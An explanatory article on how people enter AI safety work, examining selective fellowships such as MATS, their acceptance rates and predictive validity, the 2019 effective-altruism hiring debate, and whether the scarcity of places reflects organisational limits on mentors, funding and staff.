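# Competitive and community-based recruitment in AI safety, and the charge of false scarcity

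## How people enter AI safety work, and what the dispute is about

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), work out what goes on inside models (interpretability) and test models for dangerous abilities. Others work on law and policy, or found, fund and run organisations. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are usually paid and mentored training programmes of about three months. The selective ones accept about one applicant in twenty. Open courses, part-time projects and local groups take far more people. Those who work in AI safety disagree about whether the fellowships turn away people the field could use, and whether they have to.

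### A small field

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The second figure is probably low. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches introductory AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. Unless almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course, the two figures are based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

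A newer count, from March 2026, covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai also looked at people with vague job titles, bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figure too low and declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which is a fair criticism of the method but hard for an outsider to check.

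Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended, at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". A reasonable guess for the whole field today is the low thousands. Many more people are trying to enter it. A single round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew thousands of applications.

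### From course to job

A typical newcomer climbs four steps, though plenty of people skip one or take them out of order.

People usually start with an introductory course such as BlueDot's, where they work through a curriculum and discuss it online with a facilitator. Philanthropic donors fund the course, and students give up some evenings to take it.

The next step is a part-time research project, usually unpaid. SPAR, a remote programme run by the non-profit Kairos, pairs students and working professionals with an experienced researcher for a few months. Grants pay for the organisers, but participants are unpaid and fit the work around a degree or a job.

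The full-time fellowship is the step that causes most of the argument. MATS, the best-known program, gives its fellows a mentor and a stipend, funded mostly by philanthropic grants. AI companies also pay for some fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds engineers and researchers to work on questions the company ranks among its highest priorities. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their time there.

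The last step is a job at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Employers pay the salaries, but non-profits in this field depend largely on grants, so a small number of donors fund much of the route from beginning to end. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

There can be long gaps between the steps. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists free entry programmes open to outsiders, and warns that they run once or twice a year with short application windows. By October 2026, many of the cohorts for the coming winter had already closed. Someone who finishes a course in the wrong month can wait half a year or longer to apply for the next programme.

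### Ranking applicants, or bringing people along

Competitive recruitment means filling a fixed number of places with the highest-ranked applicants. Community-based recruitment means bringing people in through open courses, groups, events and volunteer projects, then helping them move towards more demanding work.

When interest doubles, a competitive programme with 50 places still admits 50 people, and its acceptance rate (offers divided by applications) halves. An open course tries to start more discussion groups, and runs into trouble only when it cannot find enough people to lead them. A selection panel also has to judge applicants' ability before they have done any work for the programme, using a form, a test and perhaps an interview. An organiser who has watched someone run a reading group for a term, or finish a small project, can judge the work itself, but the decision takes much longer.

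Most programmes fall somewhere between these two. SPAR is part-time and unpaid, like a volunteer project, but its mentors choose among applicants. Kairos also runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, a selective programme that trains students to build open AI safety groups at their universities. Many of the programmes on Larkin's map don't require a PhD or earlier publications in machine learning, which lets more people apply but doesn't increase the number of places.

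Programmes also move along the range over time. MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students, and AI Safety Camp began as a grassroots event that could offer participants little beyond their expenses. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, surveyed the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal, and called all four programmes fellowships. Garg had spent several months applying for AI safety work, mostly without success, and the distinction between a camp and a fellowship evidently matters less to an applicant in that position than to the people who run the programmes.

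Both kinds of recruitment are part of what people in AI safety call fieldbuilding, which means finding and training people and giving them somewhere to work. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their choice of path. That figure includes both selective fellowships and public podcasts, so it doesn't support either side of the dispute.

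### What "false scarcity" means

False scarcity is the claim that places are few because of how the field is organised, not because few people could do useful work. The phrase has no known author in this debate, but it is a convenient label for an argument that people have made in other terms, usually by saying that the field is short of funding, mentors, or the capacity to vet projects. In marketing, false scarcity means that a seller pretends stock is running out, but the argument about AI safety doesn't depend on anyone pretending. A programme may really have only 30 places even though the field could have arranged for 60.

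Places in training programmes, people able to do the work, and useful jobs for those people after training could each be in short supply. The effective altruism forum's entry on *talent vs funding constraints* distinguishes a lack of people from a lack of jobs using two imaginary organisations, each with ten staff and hoping to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million and cannot afford to hire the several suitable people who have written to it unprompted. An example of a shortage of places, which the entry does not include, would be a fellowship with 30 seats and 100 applicants who would all have done well in it.

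The dispute is hard to settle because AI safety has too many applicants for some roles and too few qualified ones for others. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. Those few tend to get several offers, and the next-best candidate can be so much weaker that the employer leaves the post empty, especially if it is a senior one. The think tank whose fellowship drew thousands of applications was also hiring someone to help run that fellowship at the time, and only a few qualified people applied.

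Jobs may also be scarce. Kairos and Constellation, a non-profit that runs a workspace and fellowships, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. The whole field had little more than a thousand people in 2025. Some fellows already have jobs, return to a degree or take a second fellowship, so fewer will be looking for work, but there may still not be a job for each of them.

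LinkedIn also said in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety roles had grown 91% in a year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들* (the headline ends "companies looking for 'AI safety' staff"). Anthropic was advertising for alignment researchers and engineers at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests that it finds them hard to hire. But LinkedIn's category also includes policy work and building safeguards into products, and the growth rate doesn't show how many jobs there are.

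The right remedy depends on what is scarce. Extra fellowship places help if programmes now reject able people whom employers would hire afterwards. If jobs are scarce, extra places delay rejection until people apply for work. If able people are scarce, the money would do more good spent on teaching and on reaching people who have never heard of the field.

### The hiring argument of 2019

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument, supplied AI safety with much of its early money and many of its first staff. In 2019 its members had a very similar dispute about jobs within the movement.

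The dispute began that February with an anonymous post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The author had applied for 20 positions in twelve months, several of them at organisations concerned with AI risk, and had received no offer. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The post listed the hours spent on each application: 50 for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 32 for a chief-of-staff post that ended in a two-day work trial, 22 for an analyst post at Open Philanthropy. The total was 298 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the author was paid for only four of the 20 applications. The author was hurt by the contrast with the movement's constant message that it lacked talent, and had come to hear that message as "we meant capable people. Not you."

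One person's record cannot show that any of those rejections was a mistake, and the author had dropped out of three of the 20 processes. A commenter who had looked for work in 2018 reported more success. They spent at least 101 hours on applications and were also rejected by Open Philanthropy, but they received an offer from the Oxford programme that had turned the author down. Forum writers were nevertheless still linking to the post in May 2026.

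Within weeks, Open Philanthropy published its own account. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser 2019), dated 7 March, described what was almost certainly the round in which the anonymous author had failed. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote tests and an interview. Twelve then did a three-month paid trial, and Open Philanthropy hired five people in all, one of them without a trial. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy was poor at assessing and deploying it. Much of the work was too new to define, training materials did not exist, and in most cases the hiring team could not tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial.

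Open Philanthropy said publicly that it had met more promising people than it could use, and it attributed this to its own lack of preparation. That is strong evidence for critics of today's fellowships. Defenders can cite the same account, because the limit was real while it lasted. Muehlhauser thought that finishing the missing guides and examples might take years, and until they existed Open Philanthropy could not take on most of even the very strongest applicants.

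On 9 March another anonymous author answered the first post with *EA is vetting-constrained*. The author argued that the movement had billions of dollars, many talented people without work in it and, by their estimate, at least 10 to 20 young organisations that would gladly spend the money on hiring those people. But grantmakers had too few staff to judge unfamiliar projects, so they fell back on references and safe bets. One start-up had approached at least four funders, and three of them deferred to the fourth, which kept putting off its decision. The author allowed that high standards probably explained part of the pattern, but wanted more vetting so that more organisations would get funding and create jobs.

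Some of the grantmakers who replied said this did not match their experience. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on vetting. About half the applications clearly fell short, and roughly a quarter were funded. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought the diagnosis was broadly right, but that the easy grants were gone and each new project now needed more advice, refocusing or checking before funders could be comfortable supporting it. Another commenter thought the tightest limit was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement, whom funders had to consult, and predicted that extra grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Over the course of the thread, the proposed shortage changed from talented applicants to grantmakers to experienced advisers. Fellowship organisers now also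 cite a lack of experienced people to explain why they have so few places. In 2019 there were too many applicants for the jobs, and the fellowships that have since grown up as a step towards those jobs now have too many applicants as well.

### The two positions

Critics of the competitive route argue that fellowships reject many people who could do useful work, and that places are few because of choices about money, mentoring and format that the field could make differently. They say some good people take a rejection as a judgment of their ability and leave the field. They want more of the effort to go into routes that let people show what they can do.

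Defenders of strict selection argue that a small number of very strong people produce much of the value in research, and that good mentors should spend their limited time on the applicants most likely to become such people. They say that if programmes admitted many more applicants, each fellow would get less attention and many would finish their training with no job to go to. Most defenders accept that good applicants miss out, but think that giving each fellow less mentoring would be a greater loss.

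## How competitive selection works, and how well it predicts performance

Whether strict selection is worthwhile depends partly on how well a programme can predict applicants' research performance before working with them. The fullest evidence comes from MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%.

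Most of that evidence comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short, unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026 and published on a separate website from MATS's own. They draw on application forms, mentors' ratings and alumni surveys from five cohorts, and they include recommendations for the next selection round, so somebody inside MATS almost certainly produced them for internal use. The method notes mention a file of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which suggests that an AI agent did much of the calculation and writing.

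The commentary doesn't always match the tables. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's falls from 44% to 35% over five cohorts, but is described as growing in the text under the table. The tables presumably came straight from the data, so they deserve more trust than the commentary.

### From application to offer

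MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of people left at each point in the summer 2026 round.

| Stage | People left | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one mentor stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor stream | 189 | 8.6% |
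| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The round opened in December 2025 with a general form. In its guide for applicants, MATS (2026) expected most people to finish it in one to two hours. Applicants described their background and motivation and ticked the research tracks that interested them, often more than one. About three quarters ticked the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. The other tracks were theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. A large language model screened the forms and removed 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

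The language model also graded each applicant's fit with each mentor stream. A stream is one mentor's or team's project, and it ranks and chooses its own fellows. The grades ran from "strong advance" to "strong reject", according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, and mentors could ignore them. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that only about 3% of the recommendations to advance someone led to the stream ranking that person. Mentors almost never ranked people the model had recommended rejecting, but they had seen its advice, which may have influenced them.

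The largest cut came next. MATS used a weighted score to remove 1,187 people, three in five of those still in the running, mostly before any mentor had looked at their applications. In earlier cohorts each stream had reviewed its own applicants, though the cohort that began in early 2026 added some central review. For summer 2026, MATS used the score to reduce the pool to a number of applications that mentors could read.

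The remaining 804 people chose streams and answered the questions for each. Mentors showed interest in 519 of them, usually by inviting them to a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. The 126 highest-ranked received offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

Mentors differ a good deal in whom they want. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a first-person account of applying to nine streams for autumn 2026. Eight rejected the applicant. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them, although OpenAI's own safety fellowship had earlier turned them down. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and believed their coding test score was near the bottom of the range.

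### The weighted score

For the empirical track, a language model marked each applicant's materials against written criteria, and MATS combined the marks like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The total ranges from 0 to 4. Before adding up the marks, MATS multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it came from a distant one.

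For example, an applicant with 4 for research, 3 for each kind of engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills scores 3.43 if their experience is directly relevant and 2.63 if they earned the same marks in a distant field. This 0.8 difference is larger than the gap between the average empirical applicant who reached the mentors (2.46) and the average one whose score was too low to do so (1.78). Someone with an excellent record in an unrelated subject is therefore at a large disadvantage.

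MATS chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* checks them against the mentors' choices using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1. Among 480 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the chosen weights gave 0.67, as did counting the five marks equally. Weights fitted to the data gave 0.71, with over three times as much weight on mathematics and none on machine-learning engineering, but a fitted formula usually does somewhat better on its own data than it would on new applicants.

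MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants. Much of that comes from the score's own role in selection, because mentors can hardly rank applicants whom the score has already removed. The AUC is a fairer 0.68 among applicants who reached mentors. The score helps predict whom mentors will want, but the scores of the applicants they rank and those they pass over overlap a lot.

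MATS also advanced some applicants by routes other than the score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 people reached the mentors because they had come in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 people had trained with a mentor who runs a separate selection process, and streams ranked eight of them, probably in most cases through that process. The language model's recommendations brought in 118 more, of whom mentors ranked 13, or 11%, against 19% for all empirical applicants who reached the mentors. These groups are small and unusual, but they include people whom mentors wanted and the score would have excluded. Nobody knows how many more there were among the 892 empirical applicants whom the score stopped and no other route advanced.

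The same evidence counts against the proposal in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* to automatically reject the lowest-scoring 30–40% of applicants who now reach mentors. According to the commentary, these applicants have almost no chance of being ranked, but the table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the highest. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the roughly 130 people mentors ranked. Many of the 32 had probably come in by the other routes, which a strict floor would also close.

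### What a low acceptance rate means

MATS has become much harder to get into. Its leadership has put the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted. Completed applications have risen unevenly. MATS lists 1,184 for its sixth cohort, 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the next three, and 2,210 for summer 2026, including seven duplicates.

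A shorter initial form probably explains some of the last jump. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, described having to write answers for individual streams in the initial application to the previous cohort. For summer 2026, only people who had passed the first cuts had to write them. A shorter form attracts people who would not have spent a weekend on the longer one, so the acceptance rate falls even if the number of strong applicants is unchanged. yeedrag had heard that the earlier cohort's rate was 8%.

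Some other programmes accept a smaller share of applicants. Anthropic accepted 32 of about 2,000 applicants to the second cohort of its fellowship, or 1.6%, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). The programme has grown a great deal since then, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of applicants in its call for the January 2027 cohort, so the current rate could be higher or lower. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, typically accepts around 3% and says similar programmes accept 1–5%.

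An old argument about hiring suggests that such rates make programmes look more selective than they are. Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, made it on his blog Joel on Software (2005), in response to companies that hired one applicant in 200 and concluded that they employed the top 0.5% of programmers. He imagined a million programmers, of whom the worst 199 apply for every job and never get one, while everyone else gets the first job they apply for. Each vacancy then draws 200 applicants and the employer hires the best, but that person could be anyone outside the worst 199, which means anyone in the top 99.98% of all programmers.

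The exaggeration is deliberate, but counting the same people several times certainly affects fellowship acceptance rates. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, each programme has 50 places, and nobody takes more than one place. Every programme accepts 5% of its applicants, yet 250 people, a quarter of the total, get in somewhere. So a 5% acceptance rate does not mean that the field turns away 95% of the people who want to enter it.

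Boyd Kane, who was about to join MATS as a fellow, has responded to the stronger part of the argument, that the rejected are mostly weak applicants who keep reapplying. Kane accepted that this happens in general and that some applicants fall below the bar. But fellowship mentors have publicly praised their applicants, and Kane took this as evidence that programmes also turn away capable people for lack of places. Kane thinks a 5% acceptance rate is a problem only if more than 5% of applicants could do the work.

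Mentors' praise is useful evidence, though they are more likely to remark on the best applications than on the typical one. In MATS's records, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, which fits Kane's view better than Spolsky's. Still, neither the acceptance rate nor the mentors' comments can show how many rejected applicants would have done well. Estimating that requires knowing how well selection predicts performance.

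### Applications and mentors' ratings

Predictive validity is how closely a selection score tracks later performance, usually given as a correlation. MATS measures performance by asking mentors to rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. It averages the four ratings into a mark out of 10.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares those ratings with what was known about fellows when they applied. The features were a coding-test score, education and counts of skills at different levels. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for things such as research independence and publication record. A statistical model combining the features explained 8% of the variance between fellows' ratings in the seventh cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the eighth (67) and 26% in the ninth (55).

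The overall project summary gives the result as "at most ~25%", and the commentary elsewhere gives it as less than 25%, but two of the three figures in the table are higher. The true link may well be weaker than the table suggests, because a model with several features will match some of the ratings in a small group by luck. The model for the seventh cohort had three to five features, depending on how one counts them, and with that many, even random numbers would appear to explain 5–9% of the variance among 57 people. With the seven to nine features used for the later cohorts, luck would account for 11–17%. After the standard correction for this, the figure is about zero for the seventh cohort, about 25% for the eighth and 12–15% for the ninth.

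Applications give some information about how fellows will do, but most of the difference between fellows comes from other factors, probably including their project and how well they get along with their mentor. The most consistent predictor in the application was the reviewers' score for publication record. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, it helped to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the programme, as one would expect of people who had published before.

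None of this evidence tests the weighted score used to remove 1,187 people in summer 2026, because mentors had not yet rated that summer's fellows when the analysis came out. A retrospective check applied a simplified version of the language model's marking to the résumés of fellows in the eighth and ninth cohorts. It explained about 5% of the variance in their ratings, against about 17% for the ninth cohort's central review. This is the only comparison available, and it puts the new method at a disadvantage because the simplified version left out much of the real scoring.

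### The coding test

In the same three cohorts, MATS used a standard coding assessment from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that the test predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. Among admitted fellows, however, scores were not useful for predicting mentors' later ratings. The correlation between the two was −0.11 in the seventh cohort, −0.18 in the eighth and +0.02 in the ninth (1 would mean that they rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated).

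The commentary recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS has since changed its assessments. The fellow accepted for autumn 2026 described a test that focused more on writing good checks for a language model's output than on standard programming puzzles. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS gives empirical applicants one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and has added a 20-minute reasoning test to the general form for all applicants. Mentors haven't yet worked with those fellows, so nobody knows whether the reasoning test predicts performance.

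Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a joint stream in summer 2026, designed a five-hour research-engineering task for applicants, and 87 people completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the weighted score and the task result, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation of 0.15, but that is also compatible with zero.

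### Have fellows become stronger?

If selection identifies the best applicants, fellows might be expected to improve as more people apply for each place. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average mentor ratings of 7.20 out of 10 for the sixth cohort, 7.34 for the seventh, 7.16 for the eighth and 7.52 for the ninth. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%, respectively. The commentary calls these results stable. The rise from the eighth to the ninth cohort is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of about 100, but it is a single change, and some of the mentors were different.

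MATS's leadership gave a more confident account in an online discussion shortly before the ninth cohort began. It said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores, had consistently increased. It was replying to a critic who thought that the typical fellow had become weaker, and that many could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The leadership did not accept that description, but it agreed that mentors increasingly prefer people who can carry out experiments well over those with deep knowledge of AI safety strategy, and it considered this a good thing.

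The ratings available at the time do not show a consistent increase, because the eighth cohort had the lowest average of the three. Cohorts before the sixth, which the analysis does not cover, may have scored even lower. Coding scores could also have risen while ratings stayed level, since the two are unrelated among fellows. And mentors have no fixed standard for a 7, so if the people around them get better, they may come to expect more, and the average will hardly change.

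The ratings are also crude. Mentors who give a fellow a high mark for one quality tend to give high marks for the others, and MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* concludes that the four marks mostly reflect one overall impression. MATS also scores fellows' quality during the programme separately, and this score should agree with the mentors' ratings if both measure the same thing. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. No application form could predict both well when they agree so little.

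### Why the measured link is weaker than the real one

Only people MATS admitted have ratings. This causes range restriction, which weakens a measured correlation because the data include only people who already scored high. Height helps a great deal at basketball, but it predicts who is best much less well among professional players, nearly all of whom are very tall, than among adults in general.

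The effect can be large. Suppose a score correlates at 0.4 with performance across all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% by score. Among the people admitted, the correlation drops to about 0.16. With 60 fellows to study, the measured correlation would usually fall between −0.10 and 0.40, so a useful selection method could easily look worthless. The real effect is milder at MATS, which doesn't select so strictly on a single score. However, the 87 people who took the five-hour task had already passed several cuts that depended on the score in question.

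A related problem affects the coding test. People admitted with low scores have usually impressed the reviewers in some other way, perhaps with a strong paper, while those with very high scores may have needed fewer other strengths. Among those admitted, the other strengths that low scorers tend to have hide whatever the test measures, or even make its correlation with performance negative. The finding still counts against MATS using the test to choose between people who are already strong candidates, but it does not show that applicants who cannot program would have done just as well.

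A program could settle this by admitting some applicants regardless of their scores and seeing how they do, or by following the careers of those who just missed the cut-off. The analysis includes neither test.

### Experienced researchers' first impressions

In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), LawrenceC, then at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, argued that applicants learn less from a rejection than they think. LawrenceC pointed out that reviewers for one leading AI doctoral programme were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application in the first round. Beth Barnes, who led the centre's evaluations project and made hiring decisions there, contributed a note to the post. Barnes had often felt very uncertain even after long work trials, because what usually matters is how fast a person will improve, which is harder to see than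 what they can do today. Open Philanthropy had a similar experience in 2018, when it often took two months of a trial to tell who suited the job.

The post also includes ratings from an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a 10-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of their typical size, was 1.37 points, and most ratings were between 5 and 8. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, one had originally seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

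One person's memory is weak evidence, and the researcher warned against taking it too seriously because they had reconstructed the early marks years later. Knowing how people turned out probably moved the remembered marks closer to the later ones. If so, the real first impressions were even less accurate. But a single meeting gives much less information than a MATS application, which includes references, tests and an interview.

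### Either side of the cut-off

The difference in performance between the applicants a programme chooses and the next group depends mainly on the correlation between its scores and performance. The table shows three illustrative cases, each comparing the top 5% of applicants, whom the programme admits, with the next 5%. Performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant, and the calculation assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

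| Correlation | Average of the top 5% | Average of the next 5% | Chance that a random member of the next 5% beats a random member of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 37% |

The middle row seems a reasonable guess. At a correlation of 0.4, the score accounts for 16% of the variance in performance. That is within the range of the MATS figures, although those come from admitted fellows only and could be too high or too low. Selection is well worth doing at this level, because a random member of the top 5% outperforms a random applicant from the whole pool about 73% of the time. Against a random member of the group immediately below, the figure falls to 57%, which is close to chance.

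Defenders of strict selection can reply that averages matter less than finding the few exceptional people who produce much of the value. Under the same assumptions, about 27% of the best 1% of performers in the whole pool would score in the top 5%, 14% in the next 5%, and 59% lower. An applicant in the top 5% by score is therefore about twice as likely to be one of these performers as an applicant in the next 5%. The ranking does help a programme find them, but most of them would not get an offer.

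If the programme doubled its places and admitted both groups, its average fellow would be 0.70 standard deviations above the pool's average instead of 0.83, before allowing for any loss from having more fellows per mentor.

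## Why places are few, and whether the scarcity is false

If a programme could double its places with so little loss of quality, something must be stopping it. Organisers usually say that they lack mentors and staff, and critics reply that the field could have arranged for more of both. How much the shortage matters depends on how many suitable people the programmes turn away.

### Kane's test

Kane argues that a low acceptance rate does harm only when more applicants could do the work than get in. A programme that accepts 5% of applicants when only 3% are capable has room for all of them. If 10% are capable, it turns away at least half of them. Kane thinks the field wastes capable people because it has too few ways of directing them to useful work, but doesn't want fellowships to lower their standards.

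The share of capable applicants is hard to find. The closest available measure at MATS is the mentors' rankings. Mentors rank the applicants "they'd like to work with", in the words of MATS's guide for the January 2027 cohort, and a matching process then combines their lists with the applicants' own preferences. In summer 2026 mentors ranked 8.6% of applicants, and 5.7% received offers. MATS treats being ranked as a better sign than an offer that selection picked someone out, because cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people mentors can rank. Mentors ranked 63 people who got no offer, half as many as the 126 who got one, so by Kane's test the acceptance rate was too low.

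The 63 are only a rough minimum. Some may have joined later when others declined, and some probably found a place at another programme. But mentors had little reason to rank many more people than they could take. A mentor with two places who would have been happy with any of ten applicants might rank only four. So the number ranked depends partly on the number of places and cannot show how many applicants would have done well.

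Mentors also never saw most of the applications. They ranked 13 of the 118 applicants who scored below the cut but advanced on the language model's recommendation. If they had ranked the other 892 empirical applicants below the cut at the same rate, they would have added about 98 people, and the suitable share would have risen to 13%. This assumption is generous, because the model had recommended the 118 but not the 892. Judging by the mentors' choices, MATS probably had between 1.5 and 2.3 suitable applicants for each offer.

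The surplus also varied by subject. According to MATS, mentors ranked 147 applicants who had ticked the empirical track, and 107 of them received offers, so about a quarter of those a mentor wanted missed out. Of the 75 ranked applicants who had ticked theory, 36 received offers, so about half missed out. The groups overlap because applicants could tick several tracks.

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to Weronika Żurek, who reviewed published material on hiring and training in AI safety in spring 2026. These include at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for policy work. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, a non-profit that runs short AI safety courses, gave the example of a programme with room for 25 that accepts only 15 of 100 applicants because only 15 are above a fixed standard. Such a programme passes Kane's test unless its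 standard is higher than the work requires. The claim about fellowships comes from Żurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time, so it is hard to say how common empty places are.

### What limits the number of places

Plenty of people want to be mentors, although organisers tend to blame the scarcity of places on a shortage of them. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS planned for 80 fellows but received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted about 223. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those rated 7 or higher, and some rated between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research approaches. It set these cut-offs partly to reach about 80 fellows, so a larger programme would presumably have accepted some of the mentors it rejected.

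MATS has since become more selective about mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. According to Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, the program accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022.

MATS did not fill its 80 places in winter 2024–25. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. MATS gave extra fellows to other mentors and accepted more mentors from its waiting list, but ended up with 77 fellows. It was short of mentors whom experienced researchers rated highly and who had time for more fellows on its schedule.

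A programme could add places within a single cohort by accepting more mentors rated 5 or 6. It is unclear whether their fellows would learn less. MATS has advisers' ratings of mentors and mentors' ratings of fellows, but lenient mentors would make the second set misleading. Fellows' later publications and jobs would be a better guide. If managers agreed, employers could also free up hours within months by counting mentoring as part of a senior researcher's job, whereas training new mentors takes years.

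Each MATS fellow also has a research manager, who helps to plan the project and keep it moving. Kidd has called for more research managers so that MATS can grow. Żurek thinks they are particularly hard to find, but says a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Programmes can therefore also consider people who have run projects in universities or industry. A programme could probably hire and train such people in less than a year, if it can pay them and they know enough about AI safety to be useful.

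The cost of extra places is easier to estimate. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals and travel. The stipends and computing for 63 more people would have cost about $1.7 million. The total cost would have been several times higher, because about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. For its ten-week autumn cohort, MATS (2026) kept the stipend at $5,000 a month but raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month, about twice the summer rate. Even so, several million dollars is small beside the hundreds of millions that AI safety grantmakers distribute each year. A large funder could cover it in one grant, though the programme would need to know about the funding several months before applications opened.

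Office space and visas mainly constrain in-person programmes. About half of MATS's fellows are international, and MATS cannot speed up their visas, but it can place people in London instead of Berkeley or let them work remotely if their mentor agrees. SPAR, the part-time remote programme, accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd pointed out that growth is easier for a remote programme that pays no stipends, but would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact.

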